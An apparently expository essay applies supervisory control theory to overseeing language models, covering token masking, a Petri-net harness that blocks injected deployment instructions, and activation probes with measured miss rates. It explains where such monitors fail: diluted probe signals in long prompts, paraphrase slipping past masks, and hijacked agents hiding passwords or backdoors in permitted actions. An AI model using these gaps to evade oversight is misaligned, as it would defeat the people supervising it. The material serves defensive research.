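So far the supervisor has observed every event. Suppose it no longer receives a signal when private data enters the context. Let P(x) be what the supervisor observes of a string x, which is x with the invisible events erased, so P(us) = s and P(u) = ε. The supervisor's decision can depend only on P(x), so the set of allowed events becomes S(P(x)), and it must make the same decision after any two strings with the same P(x).

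In the example, ε and *u* now look alike. The supervisor must disable s after *u*, so it must also disable s after ε. Only four strings remain:

K″ = {ε, u, e, ue}

The assistant can no longer send any message, even when no private data is present. When the supervisor can observe u, it blocks only risky messages. A probe that detects private data is meant to restore the missing signal, and its value to the supervisor depends on how reliably it does so.

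The condition that K′ now fails is observability. Lin and Wonham set it out in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988), and Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya published on the same problem in that year. K is observable if, for all strings x and x′ in K with P(x) = P(x′) and every controllable event σ,

if xσ is in K and x′σ is in L(G), then x′σ is in K.

K′ fails the test when x = ε, x′ = u and σ = s, because s is in K′ and us is in L(G), but us is not in K′. K″ passes because it never allows s, and it allows e after both ε and u, which look the same to the supervisor.

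Observability allows the supervisor to confuse two histories as long as they never require opposite decisions. If sending a message were equally safe with and without private data, it would not matter that the supervisor cannot see u.

The main theorem is that, for a nonempty K that includes its prefixes, a supervisor with L(S/G) = K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable. Observability is necessary because a supervisor that achieves K and allows σ after x must also allow σ after any lookalike x′. If x′σ is possible, it then happens in some run and must be in K. Conversely, if both conditions hold, a supervisor can achieve K by allowing, after each observation, all uncontrollable events and any controllable event that keeps at least one matching string inside K. Observability ensures that such an event also keeps inside K every other matching string after which it can occur.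 If runs must also finish, the condition on completed strings applies as before.

Such a supervisor is often built to keep a list of all the states the plant could be in, given the observations so far. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this list the current-state estimate in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*. In the example, before the assistant acts, the estimate contains two states, one with private data and one without. The supervisor disables any event that would be unsafe in either state.

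The list can become very long. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives an example in which the plant first chooses a position k and a bit, both hidden from the supervisor. It then shows n bits, of which the k-th equals the hidden bit and the others are arbitrary, and finally reveals k. The supervisor must then disable one of two events, depending on the hidden bit, so it has to remember all n bits until k appears. With n = 30, the plant has about 2,000 states and the supervisor needs at least 2³⁰, or more than a billion. A computer can easily store 30 bits, but an algorithm that lists a billion states one by one needs far more computing resources.

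Tsitsiklis also shows that small changes to the question can make it much harder to decide. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some supervisor achieves *exactly* K under partial observation. Designers often want any supervisor whose language contains a required minimum and stays within a permitted maximum, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether one exists, unless P = NP. Deciding whether a supervisor can avoid deadlock under partial observation is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

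### Why there may be no best supervisor

Partial observation has another consequence that more computing power would not remove. Suppose a plant has two events, *a* and *b*, and the language {ε, *a*, *b*, *ab*}. Both events are controllable, but the supervisor cannot see *a*, and the specification forbids *ab*. For instance, *a* might be opening a confidential file and *b* posting to a public forum. The supervisor can block access to the file, but if it grants access, it cannot tell whether the assistant has opened the file.

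The specification is {ε, a, b}. It is not observable, because ε and *a* look alike, and *b* is permitted after the first but not after the second. Two smaller languages are achievable:

- {ε, a}: the supervisor never allows *b*, so the assistant can open the file but cannot post.
- {ε, b}: the supervisor never allows *a*, so the assistant can post but cannot open the file.

Each is safe, and enlarging either would allow *ab*. Their union is the original specification, which no supervisor can achieve, so there are two maximal answers but no largest one. The theory gives no basis for choosing between them, because the choice depends on whether files or posts matter more to the user.

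The argument for a unique answer fails here because observability compares pairs of strings. {ε, a} and {ε, b} are each observable because the conflict between *a* and *b* appears only when both are in the same language. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call observability "myopic" for this reason.

The private-data example has a largest answer even though u is invisible, because u is also uncontrollable. The file example had a second answer because the supervisor could prevent the invisible event, which it cannot do here. *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) states the general result that if every invisible event is uncontrollable and the problem has a solution, then it has a largest one.

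In other cases, designers can recover a unique answer by imposing a stricter condition. The oldest is normality:

K = L(G) ∩ P⁻¹(P(K))

Here P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K. If a normal language contains a string, it therefore also contains every string of the plant that looks the same. Unions of normal languages are normal, so a largest controllable and normal language always exists. In the file example it is {ε, a}. The language {ε, b} is not normal, because it contains ε but not its lookalike a. Requiring normality thus decides between files and posts without regard to their value to the user.

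A supervisor that enforces a normal language never disables an event it can't observe, which can leave useful controls unused. Ramadge and Wonham apply normality to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections. One crossing has a stoplight but no detector, so the resulting supervisor never uses that light. The second vehicle has to wait at the station until the first has reached the last section.

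Cai and colleagues propose relative observability as a compromise. It tests lookalike strings against a fixed reference language, such as the original specification, and not just against the smaller language under consideration. This property is preserved under unions, and it still lets the supervisor disable events it cannot observe. In their track and automated-vehicle examples, it permits strictly more behaviour than normality does. In the file example, with the specification as the reference, it also selects {ε, a}, because {ε, b} must now pass the comparison with *a*. The answer is unique only relative to the reference language, and there may be other maximal answers that this method leaves out.

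### What the theorems take for granted

*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025) lists four guarantees for a supervisor computed by the standard procedure. The supervisor satisfies all modelled requirements, restricts only controllable events, can always continue to a completed task and restricts no more than necessary. These guarantees hold only for the system as the designer describes it.

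The plant model must include everything that can happen. The assistant's model allows private data to enter only before a message starts. If data could also arrive while the assistant was writing, the real plant would have two more strings, *su* and *sul*. The supervisor computed from the old model allows s at the start, so it would permit a leak even though the proof contains no error. With the corrected model, pruning removes *su* and then *s*, and the supervisor must always disable s, even if it observes every event. Including impossible strings in the model is less dangerous because it only makes the supervisor stricter than necessary, though it may make the task look unachievable.

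The designer must also know which events are controllable and which the supervisor can observe. If the assistant had a second way to send messages, one the supervisor could not block, s would in effect be uncontrollable, and by the earlier calculation no safe supervisor would exist.

The specification must be a definite set of strings. This set is easy to define for a railway, because two trains are either on the same stretch of track or not. It is harder to define which messages leak private data, for instance when a message gives a salary only as "more than last year". Ramadge and Wonham assume that the specification is available and do not address how to obtain it.

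Finally, disabling an event must always work. S(x) is a set, so an event is either in it or not, and the definition has no way to represent making an event less likely. If disabling s after u fails once in a thousand times, then *us* is possible, and so is *usl*. A guarantee that such failures are rare would be probabilistic, and the theorem does not provide one.

Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, try to do without the first of these assumptions. They suppose that the plant is unknown apart from its list of events. The designer has three finite sets of strings: those observed in the plant, those observed to complete a task, and those known to be impossible. Usually many plants are consistent with these data, so the designer looks for a single supervisor that is valid for all of them, without trying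 to work out which plant is the real one.

In their example, a robot has to reach a goal without entering a dangerous location. Several candidate maps are consistent with one observed route and the knowledge that a particular first move is impossible. A second observed route rules out one of these maps. If the data are insufficient for the whole specification, an algorithm looks for the largest part they are sufficient for.

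How much a supervisor can safely allow depends heavily on which strings the designer knows are impossible. In the private-data example, suppose the logs contain only *s*, *e* and *ue*. Unless the designer also knows that *su* or *sul* is impossible, data arrives late and leaks in one of the plants consistent with the logs, so a supervisor that is safe for all of them cannot allow *s* at the start. More logs would not help, because even a million runs without *su* would not prove that *su* cannot happen. The designer has to learn that from how the system is built, for example from software that closes the assistant's access to private data before it starts a message.

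## Text generation as the system to be supervised

The assistant that might leak private data had four events and seven possible strings. To apply the same theorems to everything a language model writes, a designer needs a plant for the text itself. The designer has to choose the events, decide which of them a supervisor can prevent, and describe every order in which they can occur.

### The prefix as the state

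The natural choice is to treat each token, user message, and tool result as an event. The state of the plant is then the prefix, because with fixed weights the prefix determines the probability of every possible next token. Supervisory control depends on which texts can occur at all, whereas in the control models that Nosrati and colleagues survey, the state is a vector of numbers that a controller moves along a path.

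The program that runs the model can mask any token before the draw, so tokens are controllable. Nobody can stop a user from typing something or a web page from containing a hidden instruction, so user messages and tool results are uncontrollable. (An operator can refuse to run the tool, but that is a decision about the call and not about what comes back.)

This plant has far more states than the ten factory machines that made the pruning procedure impractical, which had 10 million joint states. *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* (Gim and Zhong, 2025) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at more than 100,000 tokens. With 100,000 choices for each token, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible replies of 1,000 tokens.

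The supervisor does not need to list every possible prefix. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any token can follow any prefix. If we ignore how likely each token is, a single state can describe the model's reply, because every token can occur in that state and leads back to it. A second state represents waiting for a user or a tool, which gives the plant two states in total. The pruning procedure works on pairs of a plant state and a specification state, so a specification with n states gives at most 2n pairs, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The supervisor only needs to store the state that the prefix leads to in the specification's automaton, not the prefix itself.

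(Samplers that discard unlikely tokens make the real plant smaller. This does no harm if the program masks first and discards afterwards. In the opposite order, the few tokens that survive the sampler might all be forbidden ones.)

Two of the theory's conditions, observability and controllability, are easy to meet. Observability holds because the supervisor reads every token and every message. Controllability can fail only when a message or tool result arrives. For example, the specification "private data never enters the context" is not controllable, because a tool may return private data. A specification is always controllable if it accepts every incoming message and tool result and restricts only what the model writes afterwards. The remaining condition, that the model can always finish its reply, causes most of the practical difficulty.

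All of this depends on masking. If a supervisor could only make tokens less likely, every token would count as uncontrollable, and only the specification that permits every text would pass the test.

### Masking with a small automaton

The program masks forbidden tokens by adding minus infinity to their logits and leaving the other logits unchanged. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) defines masking this way. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the forbidden tokens get zero probability. In the earlier example, masking "that" removes its 8% and scales "all", "the" and "your" up to 48%, 36% and 16%.

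Suppose the reply must be a list of colours in parentheses, such as `(red,blue)`, and the vocabulary consists of `(`, `)`, `,`, `red`, `blue` and an end token. Four states are enough to specify this format.

| State | What the model has just written | Allowed next | Fewest tokens still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | `(` | 4 |
| 1 | An opening parenthesis or a comma | `red` or `blue` | 3 |
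| 2 | A colour | `,` or `)` | 2 |
| 3 | A closing parenthesis | end | 1 |

At each step, the program looks up the current state, masks every token that the third column does not list, draws one of the remaining tokens and moves to the next state. Alpay and Senturk prove that any reply that ends is then in the specification, whatever the user typed and whichever tokens the program drew. This holds because after each allowed token the text is still the beginning of some permitted text, and the end token is available only when the text is complete.

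Automata for real formats are larger but still manageable. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports 104 states for a record with five fields and 1,970 for a form with 96, with a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens. Real tokens often contain several characters, so the automaton reads them one byte at a time, and a token is allowed if the automaton can read all of it. Computing the whole mask takes 7 to 18 microseconds on a laptop, while one run of the model takes 7 to 15 milliseconds. Formats that can nest without limit also need a stack to record the brackets that are still open.

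### Dead ends

Suppose we also require that the list hold at most two colours and include red. The prefix `(blue,blue` breaks neither rule yet, but a closing parenthesis would complete a list without red, and a comma would lead to a third colour. So the program has to mask every token, and the reply cannot continue.

Control theorists call this blocking, and the same pruning removes it. If the designer deletes `(blue,blue` from the specification, the program allows only `red` after `(blue,`. Alpay and Senturk include this pruning in their definition of an allowed token, which requires that some permitted text begin with the prefix formed by adding the token.

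A length limit brings the problem back, and nearly every application has one. With a limit of six tokens, the model could write `(blue,blue,blue` under the original four-state specification and reach the limit before completing the list. Each token was allowed because some longer text would have completed it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that widely used tools such as Outlines and XGrammar check only whether a valid ending exists at *some* length. Raising the limit does not help much. In tests reported in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), the share of valid outputs hardly changed with limits of up to 4,096 tokens, because the models kept opening new nested objects, which was always allowed.

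The program solves this by using the last column of the table. It allows a token only if enough tokens would remain to finish from the next state. With a limit of six tokens, the model can write `(blue,blue`, which leaves two. Another comma would leave one token when finishing would take three, so the program masks it. A closing parenthesis also leaves one token, but finishing then takes only one, so the reply ends as `(blue,blue)`.

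In *TruncProof*, Kato and Tarashima (2026) tested such a rule on 100 tasks that ask for JSON, a common data format, with the limit set 10% above the length of the reference answer. When Gemma 2 2B always took the most probable allowed token, three existing tools produced valid JSON in 4 to 36% of cases, and the new rule did so in all of them. Asadulaev's version gave 90 valid outputs out of 90, compared with 3 without it. Asadulaev also proves that no less restrictive rule can offer this guarantee. In supervisory control terms, the rule, which already runs on a laptop, is a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor for a text format with a length limit.

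An output can have a valid format and still be wrong. In Kato and Tarashima's test, only 21% of the outputs matched the reference answer, although searching ahead over possible continuations raised this to 58%. Asadulaev asked for a record of a conference under increasingly tight token limits. At 48 tokens the record listed one attendee, named "Dr.", and at 32 it listed none and left the venue blank. Software that checks only the format would accept both records.

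### What masking does to the probabilities

Masking also changes how often the model gives each permitted reply. Alpay and Senturk show this with a model that is allowed to write only *a* or *ba*. It starts with *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40%. After *a*, it stops with probability 0.1. After *b*, it writes *a* with probability 0.01 and then stops. If we let this model run freely and kept only the permitted replies, *a* would have probability 0.06 and *ba* 0.004, so *ba* would make up about 6% of them. With masking, it makes up 40%. The mask doesn't change the probabilities of the first letter, since both are allowed, but after *b* it forces the model to write *a* and stop, which the model would otherwise do only 1% of the time.

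The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance of success after it:

corrected probability of v = p(v) × h(prefix followed by v) / h(prefix)

Here h is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from that point, would end with a permitted text. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. But computing h means adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. The 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ replies, which a supervisor could ignore, make this sum hard to compute. Dang and colleagues approximate h with a much simpler statistical model and generate several candidate replies at once, dropping those that turn out improbable.

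Let α be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at some step. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by α, so the distortion is largest when α is small. For example, if the model would otherwise begin with "The answer is" and the format requires an opening brace, α can be tiny at the first token. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion accumulates from step to step.

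None of this weakens the guarantee, which does not involve probabilities, and the output does not always get worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking the final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones, whereas masking the reasoning before the answer helps only if the reasoning the mask permits meets a further condition. This shift in probability can be a problem for safety. When a mask forbids a phrase, the phrase's probability moves to the allowed tokens, and the most probable of those may well begin a paraphrase.

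### From tokens to meanings

Paraphrase is the main reason masking cannot enforce a rule such as "do not give dangerous advice". An automaton for this rule trivially exists, because replies of limited length form a finite set and every finite set of strings has an automaton. But building it would mean sorting up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ replies into dangerous and harmless ones, and nobody knows a shorter exact description. A list of forbidden words lets through synonyms, translations and odd spellings, and it blocks a pharmacist's warning about the same drugs. Context matters too, since a dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for the child the user mentioned ten messages ago.

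The usual solution is to put a labelling function between the text and the specification. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines it as a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns the basic facts that hold at that point. The specification refers only to these facts, not to tokens. For example, the rule from the discussion of CAST says that the model must not reveal an account balance until the user has passed an identity check. This rule needs two facts, "check passed" and "balance revealed", and an automaton with three states: before the check, after the check, and violated. Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "until". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that checks whole conversations against rules of this kind.

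The automaton is now tiny and its logic exact, so the difficult part is the labelling function. Some labels are easy to get right, such as whether the user passed the identity check, because the program that runs the check returns the result. Others require judgement, such as whether "a bit less than your rent" reveals the balance. A probe is a labelling function that reads activations instead of text, and like any learned classifier it makes mistakes. A proof about the automaton covers the labels it receives, so it applies to the text only if those labels are correct.

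Labels also make it harder to define the event. A mask must allow or block each candidate token before one is sampled, but a label such as "dangerous advice" does not apply to any single token. It becomes true partway through a sentence, when the reader may already have seen most of it. One option is to withhold the reply until the labelling function has evaluated it, so that sending it becomes a single event that the supervisor can block. Another is to supervise actions that are already separate events, such as tool calls.

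### A supervisor for tool calls

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) takes the second route and is the clearest use of supervisory control theory on language model agents so far. Its main example is an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human's approval and deploys the result. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the bug description to make the agent deploy immediately. Gu and Zhu assume that the model may obey it, so they treat every tool call as an untrusted proposal, and a separate program, the execution harness, decides whether to carry it out.

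The harness keeps track of the situation with a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the marks it needs. Firing removes those marks and adds new ones elsewhere, and the distribution of marks over the places is the state. When the human approves a release, a mark appears in the place "approved", and deploying uses it up. A second deployment then requires a second approval. With a simple yes-or-no flag, an attacker could use the same approval twice. Because a place cannot hold a negative number of marks, every possible sequence of events satisfies

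deployments ≤ approvals + approval marks present at the start

Gu and Zhu derive this inequality from the structure of the net, without exploring any states. No finite automaton could enforce it for an unlimited number of approvals, because it would have to count them. A mark can also carry data. If an approval mark contains a digital fingerprint of the software that the human approved, the agent cannot use it for different software.

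The harness executes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

1. The proposal names a known action, which an interface translates into a transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for instance by comparing a recipient with a list of permitted ones.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor allows the transition in the current state.

Once the interface has identified the action, the wording of the proposal does not affect the last two checks. A request to deploy without approval fails the third check even if it is persuasive.

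The fourth check constructs its supervisor by applying the usual pruning to the states the net can reach. The agent's actions are controllable, while tool results, human decisions and outside incidents are not. Here the pruning also deletes states from which the task can no longer end, so the supervisor is nonblocking as well as maximally permissive. If the pruning deletes the initial state, no supervisor of this kind is both safe and nonblocking.

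When applied to the release agent, this calculation exposed a flaw in the plant. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and the specification forbids publishing during a freeze. In the first version of the system, a rollout goes live automatically once the agent has started it. An incident may occur during the rollout, and no supervisor can prevent either the incident or the completion. Any supervisor that enforces the specification must therefore forbid every rollout, so the agent never deploys anything. Gu and Zhu solved this by adding a separate "publish" step, which the supervisor can refuse. The new net has 32 reachable states, and the pruning keeps all 30 that are not forbidden.

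### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which safety carries over from the net to the real servers and describe, for each assumption, how a system that violates it could fail.

| Assumption | How a violation could cause harm |
|---|---|
| The net's initial state describes the system correctly | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each step changes the net and the system in matching ways | The interface mistakes a command to delete the live database for one that deletes a test copy |
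| Every state that the net does not forbid is really safe | The designer forgot to forbid states in which a password has leaked |
| No action or outside event bypasses the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly, or nobody reports an incident to the harness |

Given these assumptions, the proof is a short induction. The net describes the system correctly at the start, every step preserves this, and the supervisor keeps the net out of forbidden states. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. Isolating the agent and withholding its credentials can stop it from calling the deployment service directly. Isolation does not let the harness detect an outside incident, so the harness may have to check for a freeze before each release. The assumptions are demanding, but they concern a few dozen operational facts that engineers can check one by one,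 not what the model will write.

Gu and Zhu also ran a simulation in which a script replaced the model. At each step it proposed an injected deployment with a probability of up to 50%, and it sometimes proposed a legitimate action too early. The harness let through no unauthorised deployments in 10,000 runs at each setting. A simulated classifier that missed 10 or 30% of the injected proposals reduced the number of unauthorised deployments but did not eliminate them. Even without injections, about 15% of the classifier's runs ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes proposed deploying too early and the classifier checked only for attacks. The harness blocks all unauthorised deployments by design, since without an approval there is no mark to use up, so the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The harness also refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature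 proposals per run. The script carried on after each refusal, but a real model might not.

### The cost of being refused

In the classical theory, an event that the supervisor disables does not happen. A language model instead receives an error message and may try again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how intrusive a supervisor is by counting refusals or model calls, and they find that the most permissive supervisor can be more intrusive than a stricter one.

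In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a room first. The room is safe, but it contains a fault that the agent must not trigger. At the start, the agent proposes to enter with probability a, and otherwise proposes the direct route. Inside, it proposes the forbidden action with probability b, and otherwise proposes to leave for the goal. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, because nothing bad has happened yet, and then refuses the forbidden action as often as the agent proposes it. A stricter supervisor never lets the agent in. The expected numbers of refusals are

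- maximally permissive: ab / (1 − b)
- stricter: a / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the permissive supervisor makes 49.5 refusals and the other makes 1. The ratio grows without limit as b approaches 1. An agent with an injected instruction in its context might well keep asking for the same forbidden action like this. For a well-behaved agent with b = 0.1, the permissive supervisor is better, with about 0.06 refusals compared with 1.

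Gu and Zhu then construct the supervisor with the lowest expected cost. It refuses an otherwise safe action whenever allowing the action has a higher expected cost than refusing it. For example, the release agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose it tends to request a premature deployment when it has finished the tests but not the scan. If the probability of this request is above 43/60, or about 72%, the new supervisor makes the agent run the scan first so that it never reaches that state. At a probability of 90%, this lowers the average number of extra refusals from 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

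The calculation requires an estimate of what the agent will propose, and it assumes that a refusal does not change the agent's next proposal. Real models may adapt, repeat themselves or give up. A bad estimate can waste calls, but it cannot make the new supervisor unsafe, because that supervisor only removes permissions from one that is already safe. In the room example, one wrong estimate leads to 100 expected calls, compared with 2 for the permissive supervisor.

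### What a permitted call can contain

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, in which order and how often, but not what the actions contain. An agent that is allowed to send a message could put a password in it, and the net would record only that a message was sent. The agent could also submit a patch with a hidden backdoor, which a human might approve without noticing. Gu and Zhu place such cases outside the theorem. The harness limits which actions a hijacked model can take but does not undo the hijacking.

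A system could catch such content at the second check, the validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse. A simple program can find a password that appears verbatim in the message. If the model has encoded the password or paraphrased a confidential plan, the validator has to classify the text by its meaning. It then needs a labelling function for the kind of property that no automaton over tokens can capture, and the safety of the message depends on how reliable that function is.

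## What a probe can and cannot tell the supervisor

In the private-data example, the supervisor received no signal when private data entered the assistant's context. In a real system, the program that runs the model reads every message, tool result and token, but it can't reliably tell which text is private. If a tool returns an employee's salary, for example, the program has the salary in memory but may not recognize it as private.

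In probe-triggered steering, the supervisor observes the model through a probe, which is its only sensor in designs such as CAST. The probe's usefulness depends on whether the activations contain the information required for supervision and how much of that information the probe's output preserves.

### Activations identify the text

Information would be missing if two texts that need different treatment produced the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this essentially never happens. Let r(s) be the last layer's vector at the last token of a prompt s. If developers draw the initial weights at random and then train by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, with probability one

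r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. (The theorem assumes step sizes below 1 and components that are smooth in a strong sense, called real-analytic.)

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, so randomly drawn weights have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. Training does not undo the separation, because gradient descent cannot map a region that has volume into one that has none.

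The same team compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, given the vector at every position. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed vector matches the given one. It reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

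So the activations contain exactly as much information as the tokens. They cannot contain more, because the model computes them from the tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude that when a probe fails, the information was still present, but it may be hard to extract, like the contents of an encrypted letter. Activations are useful to a supervisor because the model has already partly interpreted the text, and the theorem does not measure how much interpretation the model has done.

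An earlier paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), uses control theory to ask whether an observer can work out a model's state from its output. It defines the state as the window of the model's most recent tokens. The observer can work out the state once the model has written enough to fill the window, since the output then is the state. An observer who also sees the prompt can do so from the start. A hidden system prompt (instructions from the operator that the user does not see) can prevent this, because several different states can then produce the same visible text. The operator's supervisor can read the system prompt, but an outside auditor may be unable to.

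Liu and colleagues also prove that the output determines the "meaning" of the current state, but they define a meaning as a set of texts that put the model in the same internal state. If the map from texts to activations is injective, each set contains only one text, so two paraphrases have different meanings. A supervisor needs much coarser categories, such as "reveals a salary", and neither theorem provides them.

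### Two texts with the same reading

Observability, as defined for invisible events, carries over to a probe if we replace "looks the same" with "has the same readings". Write R(x) for the sequence of readings that the supervisor has received by the end of the prefix x. A specification K is observable through the probe if, for all x and x′ in K with R(x) = R(x′) and every controllable event σ,

if xσ is in K and x′σ is possible, then x′σ is in K.

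In other words, two prefixes with the same history of probe readings must never need opposite decisions about the same next token. This condition is strict for text because any token can follow any prefix, so x′σ is always possible.

Whether the condition holds depends on what counts as a reading. Almost every choice of the probe's vector w gives a different score to each of finitely many distinct activations. If the supervisor could use the exact score, no two prefixes would share a reading and the condition would hold trivially. But the supervisor would then need the right decision for each score, which amounts to a list of all possible texts. A trigger reduces the score to "fired" or "not fired", so enormous numbers of prefixes share a reading.

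Suppose an assistant drafts a message, and the probe reads the draft once before the program sends it. Draft A reveals a colleague's salary and scores 0.55. Draft B quotes the salary range from a public job advertisement and scores 0.60. The supervisor should block A and send B.

| Threshold | Draft A (private) | Draft B (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Between 0.55 and 0.60 | Sent | Blocked |
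| Above 0.60 | Sent | Sent |

No threshold gives the right result for both drafts. The middle threshold distinguishes them, but it gives B the same reading as obviously private drafts that score 0.9. This one overlapping pair makes the existence theorem fail, so no supervisor that relies on this trigger can block every private message and no others.

A safe supervisor may still exist, but it has to block both lookalike drafts, just as the supervisor that could not observe private data arriving had to block every message. To set the threshold low enough, the designer must know the lowest score that any private message can have. In the classical theory, an algorithm can find every conflicting pair because automata describe both the plant and the specification. But for text, the designer has only a sample of private messages, and the next one may score lower than all of them.

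### What memory can repair

The condition compares whole histories of readings, so a supervisor that remembers earlier readings can sometimes distinguish prefixes whose latest readings are the same. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives an example of a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor reports only "dry" or "icy", and it reports "icy" both on ice and off the road.

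The probability that the car is off the road is 1/10 after the readings "dry, icy" and 13/22, or about 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". If the alarm should sound when this probability exceeds 25%, the correct rule for up to three readings is to sound it after two "icy" readings in a row. The latest reading is "icy" in both cases, but the alarm should sound only in the second because of the earlier readings.

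This monitor is correct in the sense that it fires on exactly the histories whose risk exceeds the threshold. Even so, 9 of every 22 alarms after the readings "dry, icy, icy" are false. Memory lets the monitor make the best possible use of ambiguous readings, but the monitor still cannot distinguish two runs that produce the same sequence of readings.

Van der Maas and Junges need a complete probabilistic model of the car and its sensor to calculate these risks. Nobody has such a model of how conversations become dangerous and how a probe misclassifies them. Even with a model, deciding whether a given automaton is a correct monitor is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Their prototype still found monitors that are provably correct on 10²² possible histories.

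Probes for text use simpler kinds of memory, mostly averages over recent tokens. Suppose a trigger fires wrongly on 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently each time. Requiring two firings in a row then reduces the chance of a false alarm in a 1,000-token reply from 63% to about 0.1%. The actual improvement is smaller because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, which makes their errors correlated. Averaging also doesn't remove consistent errors. A probe that misclassifies job advertisements as private data will probably do so at every token of the advertisement.

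### How often real probes are wrong

The most detailed measurements come from Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and tested them on different data. The long test prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table below gives results as percentages. Its "Security" prompts are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past breach.

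| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary / security / long | Missed attacks: short / long / several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1 / 11.4 / 0.5 | 13.7 / 99.1 / 63.3 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 / 16.8 / 13.6 | 11.4 / 1.7 / 5.4 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 / 10.1 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 87.9 / 35.9 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7 / 6.7 / 1.2 | 8.6 / 3.0 / 26.3 |
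| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3 / 14.1 / 0.7 | 8.6 / 6.1 / 13.5 |

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe but combine its scores differently. When the scores are averaged over the whole prompt, a harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens has a weight of only 1 in 9,000, so the probe misses almost every long attack. Using the highest running average catches these attacks, but a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of positions where the average could peak by accident. This version raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and on 75% of harmless conversations about security.

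An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but long prompts still dilute its signal. Kramár and colleagues chose a version that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but its training took 22 times as much compute.

The chosen probe misses about one in twelve short attacks and one in four attacks that develop over several turns. Some of these misses may be labelling errors in the test data, and the differences between the best designs are within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, does better on conversations of several turns, but it misses as many short attacks and raises more false alarms on security questions. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the category itself. The probe's readings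 can also become unreliable when someone deliberately tries to mislead it.

Anthropic's probes are closer to what a steering supervisor needs, because they read the reply while the model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its threshold to interrupt 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. Of about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain such help, with contexts of up to 20,000 tokens, roughly 1.4% succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe was almost as good as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a negligible fraction of the compute, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

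For the 1.4% figure, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point in the reply, even near the end. In the backtracking experiment by Cheng and colleagues, steering that began at the moment of detection gave worse answers than no steering, so a probe's usefulness to a supervisor also depends on how early it fires.

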